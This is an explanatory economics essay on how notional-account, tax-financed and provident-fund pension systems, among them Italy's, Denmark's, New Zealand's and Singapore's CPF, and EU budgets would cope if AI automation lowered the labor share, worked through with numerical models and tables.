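Italy's notional pension accounts earn a return based on average growth in nominal GDP over the previous five years. This works if wages and GDP grow together, as they roughly do when the labor share is stable. If the labor share falls, pension promises grow faster than the contributions that fund them.

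In a simple two-generation model, workers contribute 20 percent of their wages. The system credits these contributions with interest at the growth rate of output and pays workers the total as a pension when the next generation is working.

| | Growth case | Shrinking-payroll case |
|---|---|---|
| What the older generation contributed | 12 | 12 |
| Growth in output | 100% | 25% |
| Pensions promised | 24 | 15 |
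| Contributions from the next generation | 12 | 7.5 |
| Gap | 12 | 7.5 |

In the shrinking-payroll case, the fund can pay only half of the pensions it has promised, and it would need contributions of 40 percent of wages to pay in full. In the growth case, it can also pay only half, but it would have no shortfall if pensions only had to keep up with prices.

In the model, the labor share falls between one generation and the next, while in reality the fall would be spread over many years and the system would have pensioners of all ages. Every pension in the model also receives the full growth of output, but Italy links pensions to prices once people have retired, so the actual gap would be smaller. The model leaves out prices, changes in life expectancy and the taxes that Italy uses to support its pensions.

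The gap would eventually close if the labor share stopped falling. In the model's next period, retirees have contributed only 7.5, so if output and wages stay constant, the system owes them 7.5 and collects the same amount. Deficits would last about as long as the older generation draws pensions, which could still be several decades. A system could avoid them by crediting accounts with growth in the total wages subject to contributions, as Latvia has done. Promised pensions would then fall with revenue, and pensioners would bear the loss, as they do in Sweden.

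For the shrinking-payroll case, with jobs lost and no other policy changes, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Pensions owed | Charge needed to pay them |
|---|---|---|
| Pensions follow prices | 12 | 32% |
| German factor, α = 0.25, if cuts were legal | 10.2 | 27% |
| Swedish balancing, once complete | 7.5 | 20% |
| Accounts credited with GDP growth, as in Italy | 15 | 40% |

American Social Security would also end up paying 7.5 if it could spend only its revenue. But Sweden would reduce pensions over several years, while American retirees would receive full pensions until the reserves ran out and then lose more than a third of their benefits at once.

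Governments have tended to change these rules when they started to cause losses. Sweden softened its balancing before the first cut, and Germany suspended its factor. When Italy's five-year average of GDP growth turned slightly negative in 2014, the government decided that accounts could not lose value. All these changes responded to much smaller losses than a 37.5 percent fall in the wage bill would cause.

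## Do tax-financed universal systems fare better?

Contribution-financed pensions depend on paid work because payrolls fund them and eligibility depends on contribution records. A tax-financed universal system could avoid both forms of dependence. *AI Can Make Society Richer—If Politics Doesn’t Get in the Way* (2026), a post on the Swedish economists' blog Ekonomistas, recommends broad taxes and publicly funded welfare, which lets people bear risks that would otherwise be too great.

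Broad taxes and universal rights don't have to go together, though. A government could pay everyone a flat pension out of a payroll tax, or use income tax to cover the shortfall in a fund that pays only people with long contribution records.

### Rights that outlast a job

Denmark bases its state pension on residence. People need 40 years in the country between the ages of 15 and 65 for a full pension and at least three years for a partial one, according to Statistics Denmark's *Old-age pensioners and disability pensioners*.

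New Zealand pays a flat pension, New Zealand Superannuation, from age 65. The *New Zealand Superannuation and Retirement Income Act 2001* (Parliamentary Counsel Office, 2001) requires applicants to normally live in the country and to have spent a minimum number of years there since turning 20. That minimum is rising to 20 years for people born from July 1977 onward, according to the OECD's *Pensions at a Glance* (2023). The pension does not require a record of paid work, so a person who never found a job could draw it in full. Recent immigrants are the main group at risk of missing out.

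These rules are good for coverage, but they remove a saving that contribution-financed systems make when jobs disappear. If three eighths of all jobs vanished for good, a contribution-financed fund would eventually owe only 7.5 in pensions, while a universal system would still owe 12.

It would also have to support people of working age. Suppose that in the shrinking-payroll case the government pays everyone who loses a job 30 percent of their former wage. The lost wages come to 22.5, so these benefits cost 6.75. Pensions and benefits together cost 18.75, or 15 percent of output, compared with 12 percent at the start.

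### A broader base with unequal rates

Suppose a government taxes labor income at 16 percent and all other income at 6 percent. At the start, this raises 12 percent of total income, as much as a 20 percent payroll charge or a 12 percent tax on all income. The three taxes raise very different amounts once the labor share falls.

| Revenue from | Start | Growth case | Shrinking-payroll case |
|---|---|---|---|
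| 20% charge on wages | 12 | 12 | 7.5 |
| 16% on labor, 6% on capital | 12 | 18 | 11.25 |
| 12% on all income | 12 | 24 | 15 |

In the shrinking-payroll case, the mixed tax falls only 0.75 short of the cost of pensions that keep up with prices. Raising both rates by 0.6 percentage points would close the gap, whereas the payroll charge would have to rise by 12 points. If the government also needed 6.75 for people without jobs, both rates would have to rise by 6 points, to 22 and 12 percent. That is a large tax increase, but the tax base includes the income that has grown.

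The mixed tax still loses ground relative to the economy:

revenue ÷ output = tax rate on capital + labor-capital tax gap × labor share.

With a gap of 10 points, revenue starts at 6 + 10 × 0.6 = 12 percent of output. When the labor share falls to 30 percent, revenue falls to 9 percent of output, however fast the economy grows. Pensions that grew in line with output would therefore exceed revenue by 6 in the growth case and by 3.75 in the shrinking-payroll case. The equal tax has no gap, so it keeps raising 12 percent of output.

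### A model of European budgets

Bastani and colleagues estimate how much the tax gap matters for the 27 EU countries. They model countries that tax labor more heavily than capital and pay for services such as health care and education out of taxes. Their budget equation, with every amount expressed as a share of value added, is

deficit = public services − (labor tax rate × labor share) − (capital tax rate × capital share) − (consumption tax rate × private consumption) − other net revenue.

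Public services here include administration and defense as well as education, health care and social work. Cash benefits such as pensions belong to the last term, which stays constant as a share of value added in the main results. The deficit excludes interest on government debt. If tax rates don't change, it follows that

change in deficit = (1 + consumption tax rate) × change in services' share − labor-capital tax gap × change in labor share.

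The consumption tax rate appears in the first term because the government collects no consumption tax on services it provides free.

To predict the two shares, Bastani and colleagues use the task model described earlier, in which machines do a fraction *I* of the tasks in each sector. The cost of producing one unit is

unit cost = (cost of a task done by machine)^*I* × wage^(1 − *I*).

Automation lowers the cost of production in the private sector, and wages then rise until that cost is back up to the market price. Schools and hospitals have to pay the higher wages too, and because they rely more on people, their services become more expensive relative to other goods.

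Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who predicted in 1967 that city budgets would keep rising because education, hospitals and similar services offered little scope for productivity growth. Later theory suggests that welfare states can keep funding such services. Bastani and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Torben Andersen in which public spending stays at a constant share of GDP, at an unchanged tax rate, as manufacturing becomes more productive. In a 2017 paper, Andersen and Claus Kreiner showed that a government could raise income taxes enough to preserve services without making any household worse off. But neither paper's model includes capital, so neither covers a shift of income from workers to more lightly taxed owners.

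The EU version of the model uses data for 2023:

| | EU-27 |
|---|---|
| Public services, share of value added | 18.3% |
| Labor share | 51.9% |
| Effective tax rate on labor | 37.0% |
| Effective tax rate on capital | 19.6% |
| Tax rate on consumption | 19.6% |

Bastani and colleagues also assume two values that they can't take from the national accounts. The first is that a machine initially saves 20 percent of the cost of a task it takes over, a figure based loosely on experiments in which AI helped workers rather than replacing them. The second is that if public services become 1 percent more expensive relative to other goods, people want only 0.67 percent less of them relative to private consumption, so spending on public services takes up a larger share of the economy.

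The benchmark shock raises the share of tasks that machines do by 5 percentage points in the private sector and 2.5 points in public services. At the historical pace of automation, the private-sector change would take 25 to 50 years. The results depend on whether the government holds the quantity of public services fixed or provides as much as households would buy if they had to pay the full cost.

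| | Services follow demand | Services held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output | 12.3% | 14.0% |
| Growth in public services | 11.3% | 0% |
| Growth in wages | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Effect of service spending on the deficit | +0.09 | −2.45 |
| Effect of the lower labor share on the deficit | +0.79 | +0.91 |
| **Change in the deficit, points of value added** | **+0.87** | **−1.54** |

(The components in the first column don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

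The increase of 0.87 points is about two thirds of what the European Commission expects aging to add to EU public spending between 2022 and 2070. Tax revenue still rises in the model, but by less than the economy grows.

### Why the tax base matters more than the cost disease

Nearly all of the 0.87-point loss comes from the tax base, and we can calculate that part by hand. Automation lowers the labor share by 5 points in the private sector, which produces 81.7 percent of value added, and by 2.5 points in public services, which produce the other 18.3 percent. The average fall is about 4.5 points. Multiplying this by the tax gap of 17.4 percent gives a loss of 0.79 points.

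The cost disease adds little because costs rise only slightly. Wages grow by 2.8 percent and the unit cost of public services by 1.5 percent. Since households cut back a little when services become more expensive, the services' share of the economy rises by less than 0.1 points. The two columns differ mainly because a government that holds services fixed lets their share of value added fall by about 2 points, which more than makes up for the lost revenue.

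Bastani and colleagues don't predict which rule governments will follow. A strict freeze seems unlikely to last, since private consumption would grow by 17 percent while patients and pupils got no more than before. American spending has also tended to keep up with the economy. The assumption that services follow demand may even be cautious, because the model has demand grow only in proportion to income, and American health spending has grown faster than income. As a compromise, services could grow by 7.3 percent under the benchmark shock without increasing the deficit.

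The deficit changes in the same direction across the other scenarios, in which the private-sector shock ranges from 1 to 10 points and public services automate not at all, half as much as the private sector, or equally. It grows by 0.16 to 1.85 points when services follow demand and falls by 0.25 to 3.55 points when they stay fixed. With a fixed stock of capital, wages fall by 9 to 10 percent under the benchmark shock, but the deficit still rises by 0.47 points when services follow demand and falls by 0.34 points when they stay fixed.

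### Automating schools and hospitals

A government can make its services cheaper by automating them faster, but in the model this improves its budget only if it keeps the savings.

Suppose the private sector automates by 5 points. If the government holds the quantity of public services fixed, the deficit falls by 1.78 points when those services also automate by 5 points, and by 1.29 points when they don't automate at all. But if the quantity of services follows demand, the deficit grows by 0.92 points with faster public automation, compared with 0.83 points without it.

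The private sector sets the wage for the whole economy, so automating public services frees workers to produce other things without changing their pay. Total labor income and the revenue from taxing it therefore stay the same. All the additional income goes to owners of capital, who pay lower tax rates. As the economy grows, people also want more health care and education, and the government spends most of its savings from automation on providing them.

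The effect is small, and in the Netherlands and Luxembourg it is very slightly reversed. AI that makes public employees more productive without replacing them has a clearer benefit. If it helps teachers prepare lessons or doctors diagnose patients, services become cheaper and no income moves to capital, so the deficit shrinks under both rules.

### Savings from letting benefits lag

The main results assume that cash benefits grow as fast as the economy. Most countries instead link pensions to prices or wages, and in the benchmark scenario output grows much faster than either.

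Governments in the EU paid cash benefits worth 17.6 percent of value added in 2023. Bastani and colleagues calculate that these benefits would fall by about 2.0 points relative to value added if they only kept up with prices, and by about 1.5 points if they followed wages. Either change would more than offset the 0.87-point increase in the deficit, improving the budget balance by about 1.1 or 0.7 points, respectively.

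Solvency improves here because benefits become less adequate relative to the size of the economy. Pensioners whose benefits follow wages keep pace with workers, but both gain 2.8 percent while the economy grows by more than 12 percent. The calculation also assumes that the number of claimants doesn't change. If AI put people out of work, total spending on benefits could rise even though each payment lagged behind output.

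### Capital with foreign owners

In the main version of the model, EU residents own all the capital. They pay capital tax on their income and consumption tax when they spend it, so the government recovers part of the tax revenue it loses on wages.

This assumption is optimistic for countries that buy most of their AI from abroad. Bastani and colleagues therefore also suppose that foreign investors finance all the capital that automation adds. Foreigners then own about a fifth of the capital stock. If countries tax capital income only where its owners live, the deficit rises by 2.9 points of value added, whether or not services follow demand. The government loses both taxes on the income that goes abroad. Residents' income grows only through wages, so they demand hardly any more services.

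If countries instead tax capital where firms use it, the deficit rises by only 0.8 points when services follow demand and 0.2 when they stay fixed. The deficit therefore depends much more on where countries tax capital than on how much the cost of services rises. The figure of 2.9 is an extreme case, because residents would normally finance some of the new capital and earn income on investments abroad.

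### Which countries lose most

The benchmark shock, applied to each country separately, raises the deficit by between 0.41 points of value added in Luxembourg and 1.43 in Slovakia when services follow demand. The ranking closely follows the labor-capital tax gap and depends little on the size of public services. The last column of the table calculates the effect of a 30-point fall in the labor share by multiplying that fall by the tax gap, with tax rates and spending shares unchanged.

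| Country | Tax gap, points | Public services, % of value added | Change in deficit, services follow demand | Change in deficit, services fixed | Net revenue loss if the labor share fell by 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 29.1 | 16.1 | +1.43 | −0.98 | 8.7 |
| Sweden | 22.6 | 20.8 | +1.10 | −1.65 | 6.8 |
| Germany | 17.5 | 19.1 | +0.86 | −1.30 | 5.3 |
| Denmark | 14.2 | 19.5 | +0.74 | −1.74 | 4.3 |
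| France | 11.6 | 21.3 | +0.59 | −1.93 | 3.5 |
| Netherlands | 7.1 | 20.9 | +0.42 | −2.53 | 2.1 |

These results have little to do with whether a welfare state is financed by contributions or taxes. Denmark is more exposed by this measure than France or the Netherlands, even though it collects almost no social contributions. France taxes labor at 39 percent, compared with 36 percent in Denmark, but it also taxes capital at 27 percent, compared with 22. Slovakia is exposed because it taxes capital at only 9 percent.

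These results cover the whole budget. In France, general taxes would have to make up the shortfall in the social insurance funds, which requires a political decision. In Denmark, the same treasury already collects the taxes and pays the pensions.

The ranking also depends on how statisticians measure capital income. Counting two thirds of self-employment income as labor income moves Greece from second place to twenty-third. Sweden's increase falls from 1.10 to 0.91 points if its large payroll taxes count as part of labor income. Including property and wealth taxes also makes the gap look narrower, although their revenue might not rise with profits. Without them, the EU's capital tax rate falls from 19.6 to about 14.6 percent.

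The model is less informative about a collapse than about ordinary automation. Its largest shock lowers the EU labor share from about 52 percent to about 42 percent if services follow demand, or about 40 percent if they stay fixed. Everyone keeps a job, so nobody claims unemployment benefits. There is only one type of worker, so the model can't show what happens if AI mainly replaces highly paid people who face high tax rates. It also has no saving or investment, so all income that stays in the country is eventually subject to consumption tax, though in reality owners of capital might save much of it. Bastani and colleagues think their results probably understate the pressure on budgets because automation may reduce employment. New tasks for people or heavily taxed AI profits would reduce that pressure.

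### Denmark's state pension and occupational savings

Denmark would lose less revenue than its dependence on income tax suggests. If its labor share halved, revenue from taxes on labor would fall by about 9 percent of GDP, by the rough estimate given earlier. At current rates, taxes on the income that moved to capital would replace more than half of that loss, leaving a net loss of about 4 percent of value added.

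Denmark also starts with strong public finances. The finance ministry's projection, *Opdateret 2030-forløb*, estimates that Denmark could permanently spend 1.4 percent of GDP more, or tax that much less, and stay solvent. This margin would cover the benchmark shock of 0.74 points, but a halving of the labor share would cost more than twice the margin. Better Finance, a European investors' group, sees a further risk if Denmark departs far from its rule of raising the retirement age with life expectancy.

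Denmark's state pension has two parts, according to *State Pension*, borger.dk's official guide for residents. In 2026, everyone with a full pension receives a basic amount of 7,544 kroner a month. A single person can also receive a supplement of up to 8,729 kroner, which the government reduces for people with other income, including capital income and occupational pensions but not income from work.

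Most Danish employees save a percentage of their wages in an invested fund for an occupational pension. This makes Denmark unusual, since public pensions provide most of retirees' income in many EU countries. *The road to more risky assets in the Danish pension sector*, a paper from Denmark's central bank, Danmarks Nationalbank, notes that occupational pensions may have helped the country's public finances. One way they do this is by reducing the income-tested supplement to the state pension. For a single pensioner, the supplement falls by 30.9 percent of other income above 99,200 kroner a year and reaches zero at 438,190 kroner (Staugaard, 2025, *Forstå din folkepension*).

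If people earned less during their working lives, they would retire with smaller occupational pensions and claim more from the state. The table shows the amounts, in kroner a year before tax, for a single person whose only other income is an occupational pension.

| | Original pension | Occupational pension 37.5% lower | No occupational pension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupational pension | 200,000 | 125,000 | 0 |
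| State pension | 164,100 | 187,300 | 195,300 |
| Total income | 364,100 | 312,300 | 195,300 |

In the middle column, the retiree's income falls by 14 percent, and the state pays 14 percent more. Someone who never had an occupational pension would receive the full state pension, but their income would be little more than half that of the person in the first column. The Danish system would still give people without work a pension, but they would have much less income than those who had built up savings.

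The additional cost would grow slowly, because people close to retirement have already saved most of their pensions. Their funds could even do well if AI raised the value of capital. This would reduce spending on supplements for several decades, until a generation with lower lifetime wages began to retire.

Danish pension funds invest heavily abroad, so Danes could also receive some of the profits of foreign AI companies. This matters because Danish firms use a lot of AI but mostly buy it ready-made. *Kunstig intelligens kan løfte produktiviteten i dansk økonomi* (Abildgren and Jensen, 2026), by two economists at the central bank, reports that 42 percent of firms used AI in 2025, the highest share in the EU, while only about one in four developed their own AI systems. It estimates that AI could add between 0.1 and 1.0 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years. Danish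 productivity has recently grown by 0.5 percent a year, so the upper end of that range would help a great deal, as long as Denmark could tax enough of the income.

### New Zealand's link to average wages

New Zealand Superannuation is simpler than the Danish pension. For a single person living alone it was worth about 40 percent of gross average earnings in 2022, according to the OECD, and retirees' savings don't reduce it. New Zealanders also save a share of their wages through KiwiSaver. The default contribution rate for both workers and employers rose to 3.5 percent in April 2026 and will reach 4 percent in 2028, according to Scoop's *The “Growth” Budget In A Shrinking World*. If lower wages shrank KiwiSaver balances, retirees would bear the whole loss, and the government's pension bill wouldn't rise, as it would in Denmark.

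The government raises the pension each April in line with consumer prices. It must also keep the rate for a couple between 66 and 72.5 percent of the average weekly wage after tax, as the Ministry of Social Development's *Calculations used for a married couple's superannuation* (2024) explains. That average comes from a survey of the ordinary-time wages employers pay, so it measures what the average job pays rather than the total wage bill.

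In the shrinking-payroll case, this link, like others to average pay, would save nothing if some jobs disappeared and the remaining jobs paid the same. If instead everyone kept their job at 37.5 percent lower pay, a couple's pension worth 66 percent of the old average wage would be worth 106 percent of the new one. Read literally, the 72.5 percent ceiling would then require cutting the pension by almost a third, and pensions would cost about 8.2 instead of 12.

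Because the rule uses wages after tax, pensions also depend on how the government raises money. A higher income tax on wages would lower both the floor and the ceiling, so pensioners could share the cost, while a higher tax on profits would lower neither.

Governments have changed the wage link before. In Scoop's *Super pledge honoured*, then finance minister Michael Cullen said that a National-led government lowered the floor from 65 to 60 percent in 1999 and a Labour-led government restored it in 2000. Weakening the link would now save much more. RNZ's *GST at 32 percent, pension age of 72 among Treasury solutions* (2025) reports the Treasury's calculation that linking pensions to prices alone would save about as much as raising the pension age to 72.

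The Treasury is responding to an aging population, not to AI. The number of people receiving the pension should rise from 928,000 in 2024/25 to 1,084,000 in 2029/30, according to interest.co.nz. If policies don't change, government debt would reach about 200 percent of GDP by 2065, according to slides from a seminar at Victoria University of Wellington. To stabilize debt through taxes alone, the government would have to raise either the average tax on labor income from 21 to 32 percent or the goods and services tax from 15 to 32 percent.

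A pension without contributions can still depend heavily on workers. The Retirement Commission's *Aotearoa New Zealand in 2050* describes the country's pension system as pay-as-you-go. It estimates that keeping the system unchanged would require 5 to 10 percent more tax revenue per worker, unless the government cut other services or let debt rise above 100 percent of GDP.

According to the seminar slides, there also isn't enough taxable income in the top tax brackets and in capital income to meet the pressure on spending. That conclusion is based on how New Zealanders earn their income today. A collapse in the labor share would increase capital income, but the government could use the increase to pay pensions only if the new profits were taxable in New Zealand.

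## How would Singapore's provident fund cope?

Singapore's government has promised much less than New Zealand's, which owes the same pension to people who never worked as to lifelong workers and has to find the money even if wages collapse. Singapore's main pension scheme, the Central Provident Fund (CPF), dates from 1955 and gives each member a set of personal savings accounts. Lower wages can't leave the fund with a shortfall, because it owes members only what their accounts hold, plus interest. But members would save less from lower wages and could retire poor.

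### From wages to a lifelong payout

Employees who are citizens or permanent residents have to contribute, and so do their employers. Contribution rates fall after age 55, according to the CPF Board (2026), which runs the fund. The money goes into three accounts, in proportions set out in the CPF Board's *CPF Allocation Rates from 1 January 2026*. From 55, a Retirement Account replaces the Special Account. Every figure in the table is a percentage of wages.

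| Age | Employer | Employee | Total | Ordinary Account | Special or Retirement Account | MediSave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 35 | 17 | 20 | 37 | 23 | 6 | 8 |
| 35 to 45 | 17 | 20 | 37 | 21 | 7 | 9 |
| 45 to 50 | 17 | 20 | 37 | 19 | 8 | 10 |
| 50 to 55 | 17 | 20 | 37 | 15 | 11.5 | 10.5 |
| 55 to 60 | 16 | 18 | 34 | 12 | 11.5 | 10.5 |
| 60 to 65 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 | 3.5 | 11 | 10.5 |
| 65 to 70 | 9 | 7.5 | 16.5 | 1 | 5 | 10.5 |
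| Over 70 | 7.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 1 | 1 | 10.5 |

In January 2027 the total contribution rate to the Central Provident Fund (CPF) will rise to 35.5 percent of wages for workers aged 55 to 60 and to 26 percent for those aged 60 to 65. Any part of a monthly wage above 8,000 Singapore dollars is exempt, according to Home & Decor's *CPF Income Ceiling increased to $8,000 in 2026*.

Members can use the Ordinary Account to buy a home or pay for education. MediSave covers medical bills and health insurance premiums, and only the Special Account is mainly for retirement. A 30-year-old who earns S$5,000 a month saves S$1,850 of it, including the employer's share, but only S$300 goes into the Special Account. Many members pay their mortgage from the Ordinary Account, so workers who lose their jobs also lose the contributions that usually cover their mortgage payments.

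The government sets the interest rates by formula, with a minimum. Yasmine (2026), in *4% interest rate floor for CPF Special, MediSave, Retirement accounts extended*, reports that the Ordinary Account follows local banks' interest rates and pays at least 2.5 percent. The other accounts follow the yield on ten-year government bonds plus one percentage point, and pay at least 4 percent until the end of 2027. Members currently get the minimum rates because both formulas give less. On their first S$60,000, they also earn an extra 1 percentage point before age 55 and up to 2 extra points afterward.

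At 55, members' Special Account savings move into the Retirement Account, up to the Full Retirement Sum, which is S$220,400 for people who turn 55 in 2026. Anything above that goes into the Ordinary Account, and members can withdraw it. Members who own a home with a long enough lease need to keep only half as much, the Basic Retirement Sum of S$110,200.

From 65, members can start receiving monthly payouts from CPF LIFE, a lifelong annuity. The CPF Board (2025) enrolls anyone born in 1958 or later who has at least S$60,000 in the Retirement Account when payouts start. According to the CPF Board's *How much CPF payouts can I get every month*, a man who sets aside the Full Retirement Sum at 55 can expect S$1,780 a month from 65, while a man who sets aside the Basic Retirement Sum can expect S$950. Each year he waits, until 70, raises the payout by up to 7 percent. These amounts are for the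 standard plan, whose payouts don't rise with prices, so 2 percent inflation would cut their value by about a third in 20 years.

### People the fund covers poorly

Employees made up 88.2 percent of Singapore's employed residents in 2026, according to *Real incomes in S’pore rise but at slower pace in 2026* (Salim, 2026). Most of the others are self-employed. Self-employed people must contribute to MediSave but can choose whether to save for retirement through the CPF.

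Drivers and couriers who work through platforms used to be in the same position. Since January 2025, those born in or after 1995 have had to contribute to all three accounts, and older workers can opt in, according to The Edge Singapore. Their contribution rates will rise until 2029 to match those for employees. To offset part of the loss in take-home pay, the government is refunding lower earners 75 percent of this year's increase in their own retirement and housing contributions.

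Of the 41,000 active members who turned 55 in 2025, 73.4 percent had either set aside the Full Retirement Sum or set aside the Basic Retirement Sum and owned a home (Chor 2026, *More hit CPF retirement targets at 55*). Active members are those who received a contribution in the current month or the previous three, so the figure leaves out most self-employed people and anyone who has been out of work for longer. AI could greatly enlarge the second group. The 696,000 members who drew retirement payouts in 2025 received only about S$647 a month on average, partly because older generations earned and saved less.

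### Why the fund has no deficit to finance

The CPF, unlike a pay-as-you-go fund, pays each member's pension from that member's savings, so what it owes members always matches the assets it bought with their money.

Suppose a provident fund collects 20 percent of wages in the shrinking-payroll case. Contributions fall from 12 to 7.5. Existing pensioners lose nothing, and the fund has no gap of 4.5 to close, because the pensioners' savings are already in their accounts. The next generation saves less and gets smaller pensions.

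Sweden's balancing rule also eventually reduces pension spending to 7.5, but it spreads the loss across everyone in the system, including retirees. In a provident fund, the loss falls on the workers whose wages fell. If everyone's pay drops by 37.5 percent, each worker saves 37.5 percent less. If 37.5 percent of jobs disappear instead, the workers who keep their jobs save as much as before and the others save nothing.

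CPF LIFE does pool one risk, since members who die early help pay for those who live long. But the CPF Board can adjust payouts if interest rates or life expectancy change. The government is exposed mainly because it guarantees members' savings and interest. If contributions fell while older members kept withdrawing, it would have to sell some of its own investments to repay them.

### Losing work at 40

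We can estimate how much a member could lose by comparing two people who start work at 25 on S$5,000 a month. That was the median pay for full-time employed residents in 2025, excluding employers' contributions, according to DollarsAndSense. One works until 65 and the other loses paid work for good at 40. Both spend their whole Ordinary Account on housing until 55.

The calculation holds wages, prices and the 2026 rules constant. It uses 4 percent interest on the Special Account and 2.5 percent on the Ordinary Account, and leaves out the extra interest paid before age 55, which is worth at most S$600 a year. The payouts come from the CPF Board's published table, with linear interpolation between its entries.

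| | Works until 65 | Stops at 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Special Account at 40 | S$75,300 | S$75,300 |
| Special Account at 55 | S$238,400 | S$135,700 |
| Moved into the Retirement Account at 55 | S$220,400 | S$135,700 |
| Retirement Account at 65 | S$330,100 | S$207,100 |
| Ordinary Account at 65 | S$152,600 | 0 |
| **Monthly payout from 65** | **S$1,780** | **S$1,140** |
| Monthly payout if the Ordinary Account is added | S$2,570 | S$1,140 |

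By 55, the worker who stops at 40 has contributed 42 percent as much to the Special Account as the other worker, but has a balance 57 percent as large because early savings earn interest for longer. The early stopper's payout is 44 percent of what the other worker could get by putting everything into the annuity.

Interest helps much less once prices rise. If prices and wages both grew by 2 percent a year, the two Special Accounts would hold about S$177,000 and S$87,000 at age 55, in today's money.

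The years before retirement would be harder than retirement itself. Members generally can't withdraw their savings before 55, and even then someone below the Basic Retirement Sum can take out only S$5,000. A worker who loses a job at 40 therefore goes 15 years without wages, with almost no access to the account and a mortgage it no longer pays. The other worker, still employed, puts another S$165,000 from the Ordinary Account into housing over those years.

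### When does saving beat pay-as-you-go?

Savings would still grow while members were out of work. Economists use a comparison called the Aaron-Samuelson condition, after papers by Paul Samuelson in 1958 and Henry Aaron in 1966, to judge whether a funded account like this gives workers more for their contributions than a pay-as-you-go pension.

Suppose each generation pays a fixed percentage of its wages to support the one before. When today's workers retire, they receive the same percentage of the next generation's wages. Their return is therefore the growth of the wage bill. Saving in a fund does better if

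1 + *r* > (1 + *n*)(1 + *g*),

where *r* is the return on the fund's investments, *n* is the growth in the number of workers and *g* is the growth in the average wage, all over the same period.

Under the break-even rule, a falling labor share holds back the wage bill, so it lowers the return on pay-as-you-go contributions even if output grows quickly. The table shows that average annual return if the worked cases unfold over 30 years.

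| | Growth case | Shrinking-payroll case |
|---|---|---|
| If the labor share stays at 60% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| If the labor share falls to 30% | 0% | −1.6% |

In the growth case, any positive return on savings would beat pay-as-you-go. In the shrinking-payroll case, even cash that earned no interest would beat it, since prices are constant. The shift toward capital could also raise *r*, although investors might add so much capital that returns fell again.

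This is a strong argument for funded pensions, but it concerns the return on each dollar of contributions. A person without wages contributes nothing, so no rate of return would give them a pension. Switching to a funded system also has a cost, even when the condition holds. If Germany put all its pension contributions into individual accounts, it would still owe pensions to people who had paid into the old system, so one generation would have to pay for those pensions as well as its own. Singapore avoided this problem because it started with a provident fund.

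CPF members earn 2.5 or 4 percent on most of their savings, before inflation, rather than *r*. The Ministry of Manpower's *Summary Table* (2026) shows that median income from full-time work, including employers' contributions, grew by 3.9 percent a year between 2015 and 2025. As a rough guide, a pay-as-you-go system would have beaten the Ordinary Account over that decade and about matched the other accounts, even with no growth in the number of workers. The government's investments have earned more.

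### Who gets the return on the reserves

The CPF Board puts members' savings into special government bonds that pay exactly the interest it owes them. The government pools the proceeds with other money, such as budget surpluses and receipts from land sales (CPF Board, *What are CPF monies invested in?*). GIC, a state-owned investment company, invests this money around the world. Members get the set interest rates whatever GIC earns, as a minister confirmed in reply to a question in Parliament (Rajah 2025, *Impact of Increased Volatility in GIC's Returns on Interest Rates*). The government keeps any return above those rates and bears the loss if returns are lower.

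GIC earned 5.6 percent a year in US dollars over the 20 years to March 2026, or 3.4 percent after inflation (Subhani, 2026, *GIC returns fall amid market volatility*). Singapore's inflation averaged a little under 2 percent a year over the past decade, so the CPF paid roughly 0.7 percent after inflation on the Ordinary Account and 2.2 percent on the others. The comparison is imprecise because the periods differ and the Singapore dollar has risen against the US dollar, which lowers GIC's return in Singapore dollars. Still, members have probably given up a substantial return, especially on the Ordinary Account.

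The CPF Board says in *Why aren't GIC's returns fully passed through to CPF members?* that members give up some of those returns in exchange for taking no investment risk. That protection is valuable to someone about to retire but worth less to a 30-year-old who can wait out a crash, and it could cost members a lot in forgone returns if the labor share collapsed. Higher profits around the world would raise GIC's returns, but CPF rates would rise only if bond yields or bank rates rose well above their current levels.

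Members might still benefit as citizens, because the government can spend up to half of the expected return on its reserves each year. The Ministry of Finance's *Analysis of Revenue and Expenditure* (2026) puts this contribution to the budget at S$28.5 billion for the 2026 fiscal year. That is 17.4 percent of revenue, or about 3.4 percent of GDP, and more than the S$21.8 billion expected from personal income tax. The contribution comes from returns on all the reserves, including past surpluses, so it isn't just interest withheld from CPF members.

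Singapore's budget would cope well with a falling labor share. Corporate income tax is its largest tax and should bring in 23 percent of revenue. In the 2025 fiscal year, personal income tax and a levy on employers of foreign workers together supplied less than 18 percent. On average, OECD countries get almost half of their tax revenue from income tax and social contributions.

The government could also afford to do much more for retirees. The CPF paid out S$5.4 billion in retirement income in 2025. Doubling every payout would have cost the budget the same amount again, which is less than a fifth of the reserves' contribution and less than the S$8.5 billion surplus planned for 2026. The cost would be higher if more people had no savings, but a lack of money isn't why Singapore's tax-financed support is small.

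### Support from taxes

Several programs supplement the accounts:

- Workfare adds cash and CPF savings to the earnings of low-paid workers.
- Silver Support pays cash every quarter to people aged 65 and over who earned little during their working lives and have limited family means.
- A one-off CPF top-up of up to S$1,500 will reach more than 782,000 Singaporeans aged 50 and over by December 8, according to Neo (2026), in *Over 782,000 Singaporeans born in or before 1976*.
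- SkillsFuture Jobseeker Support, launched in 2025, pays up to S$6,000 over six months to people who lose their jobs involuntarily.

These programs would do little for the worker who stopped at 40. Workfare requires a job. The top-up goes to people who have less than S$110,200 in retirement savings and own no more than a modest home, and this worker would have too much saved at 55 to qualify. Silver Support takes account of how much people had contributed by 55, and 15 years of contributions at the median wage could disqualify the worker. Jobseeker Support would help for only six months of the 25 years between 40 and 65.

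The scheme might not help at all, because it excludes people who earned more than S$5,000 a month. Median income including employers' contributions rose from S$5,775 in 2025 to S$6,021 in 2026 (Tan, 2026, *Real income growth slows, non-PMET unemployment up*). If wages before those contributions rose in proportion, the median is now about S$5,200, so more than half of full-time workers earn too much to qualify.

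### The debate in 2026

The government's main proposal for the CPF itself is a new voluntary investment scheme, due in the first half of 2028. Two or three private companies will offer funds that hold mostly shares while members are young and move into bonds as they approach retirement. Human Resources Online's *CPF to roll out new low-cost lifecycle investment scheme in 2028* reports that the CPF Board will cap the fees and expects to name the companies in early 2027.

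This would give members a larger share of the return to capital, which would matter if capital took a larger share of income. But the scheme will use the eligibility rules of the existing CPF Investment Scheme, which require members to leave S$20,000 in the Ordinary Account and S$40,000 in the Special Account. Suppose the worker who stopped at 40 invested the rest of the Special Account and earned 5.6 percent a year until 55. That would raise the balance from S$135,700 to about S$152,000 and the monthly payout from S$1,140 to about S$1,265, which is too little to make up for 25 years of missing contributions.

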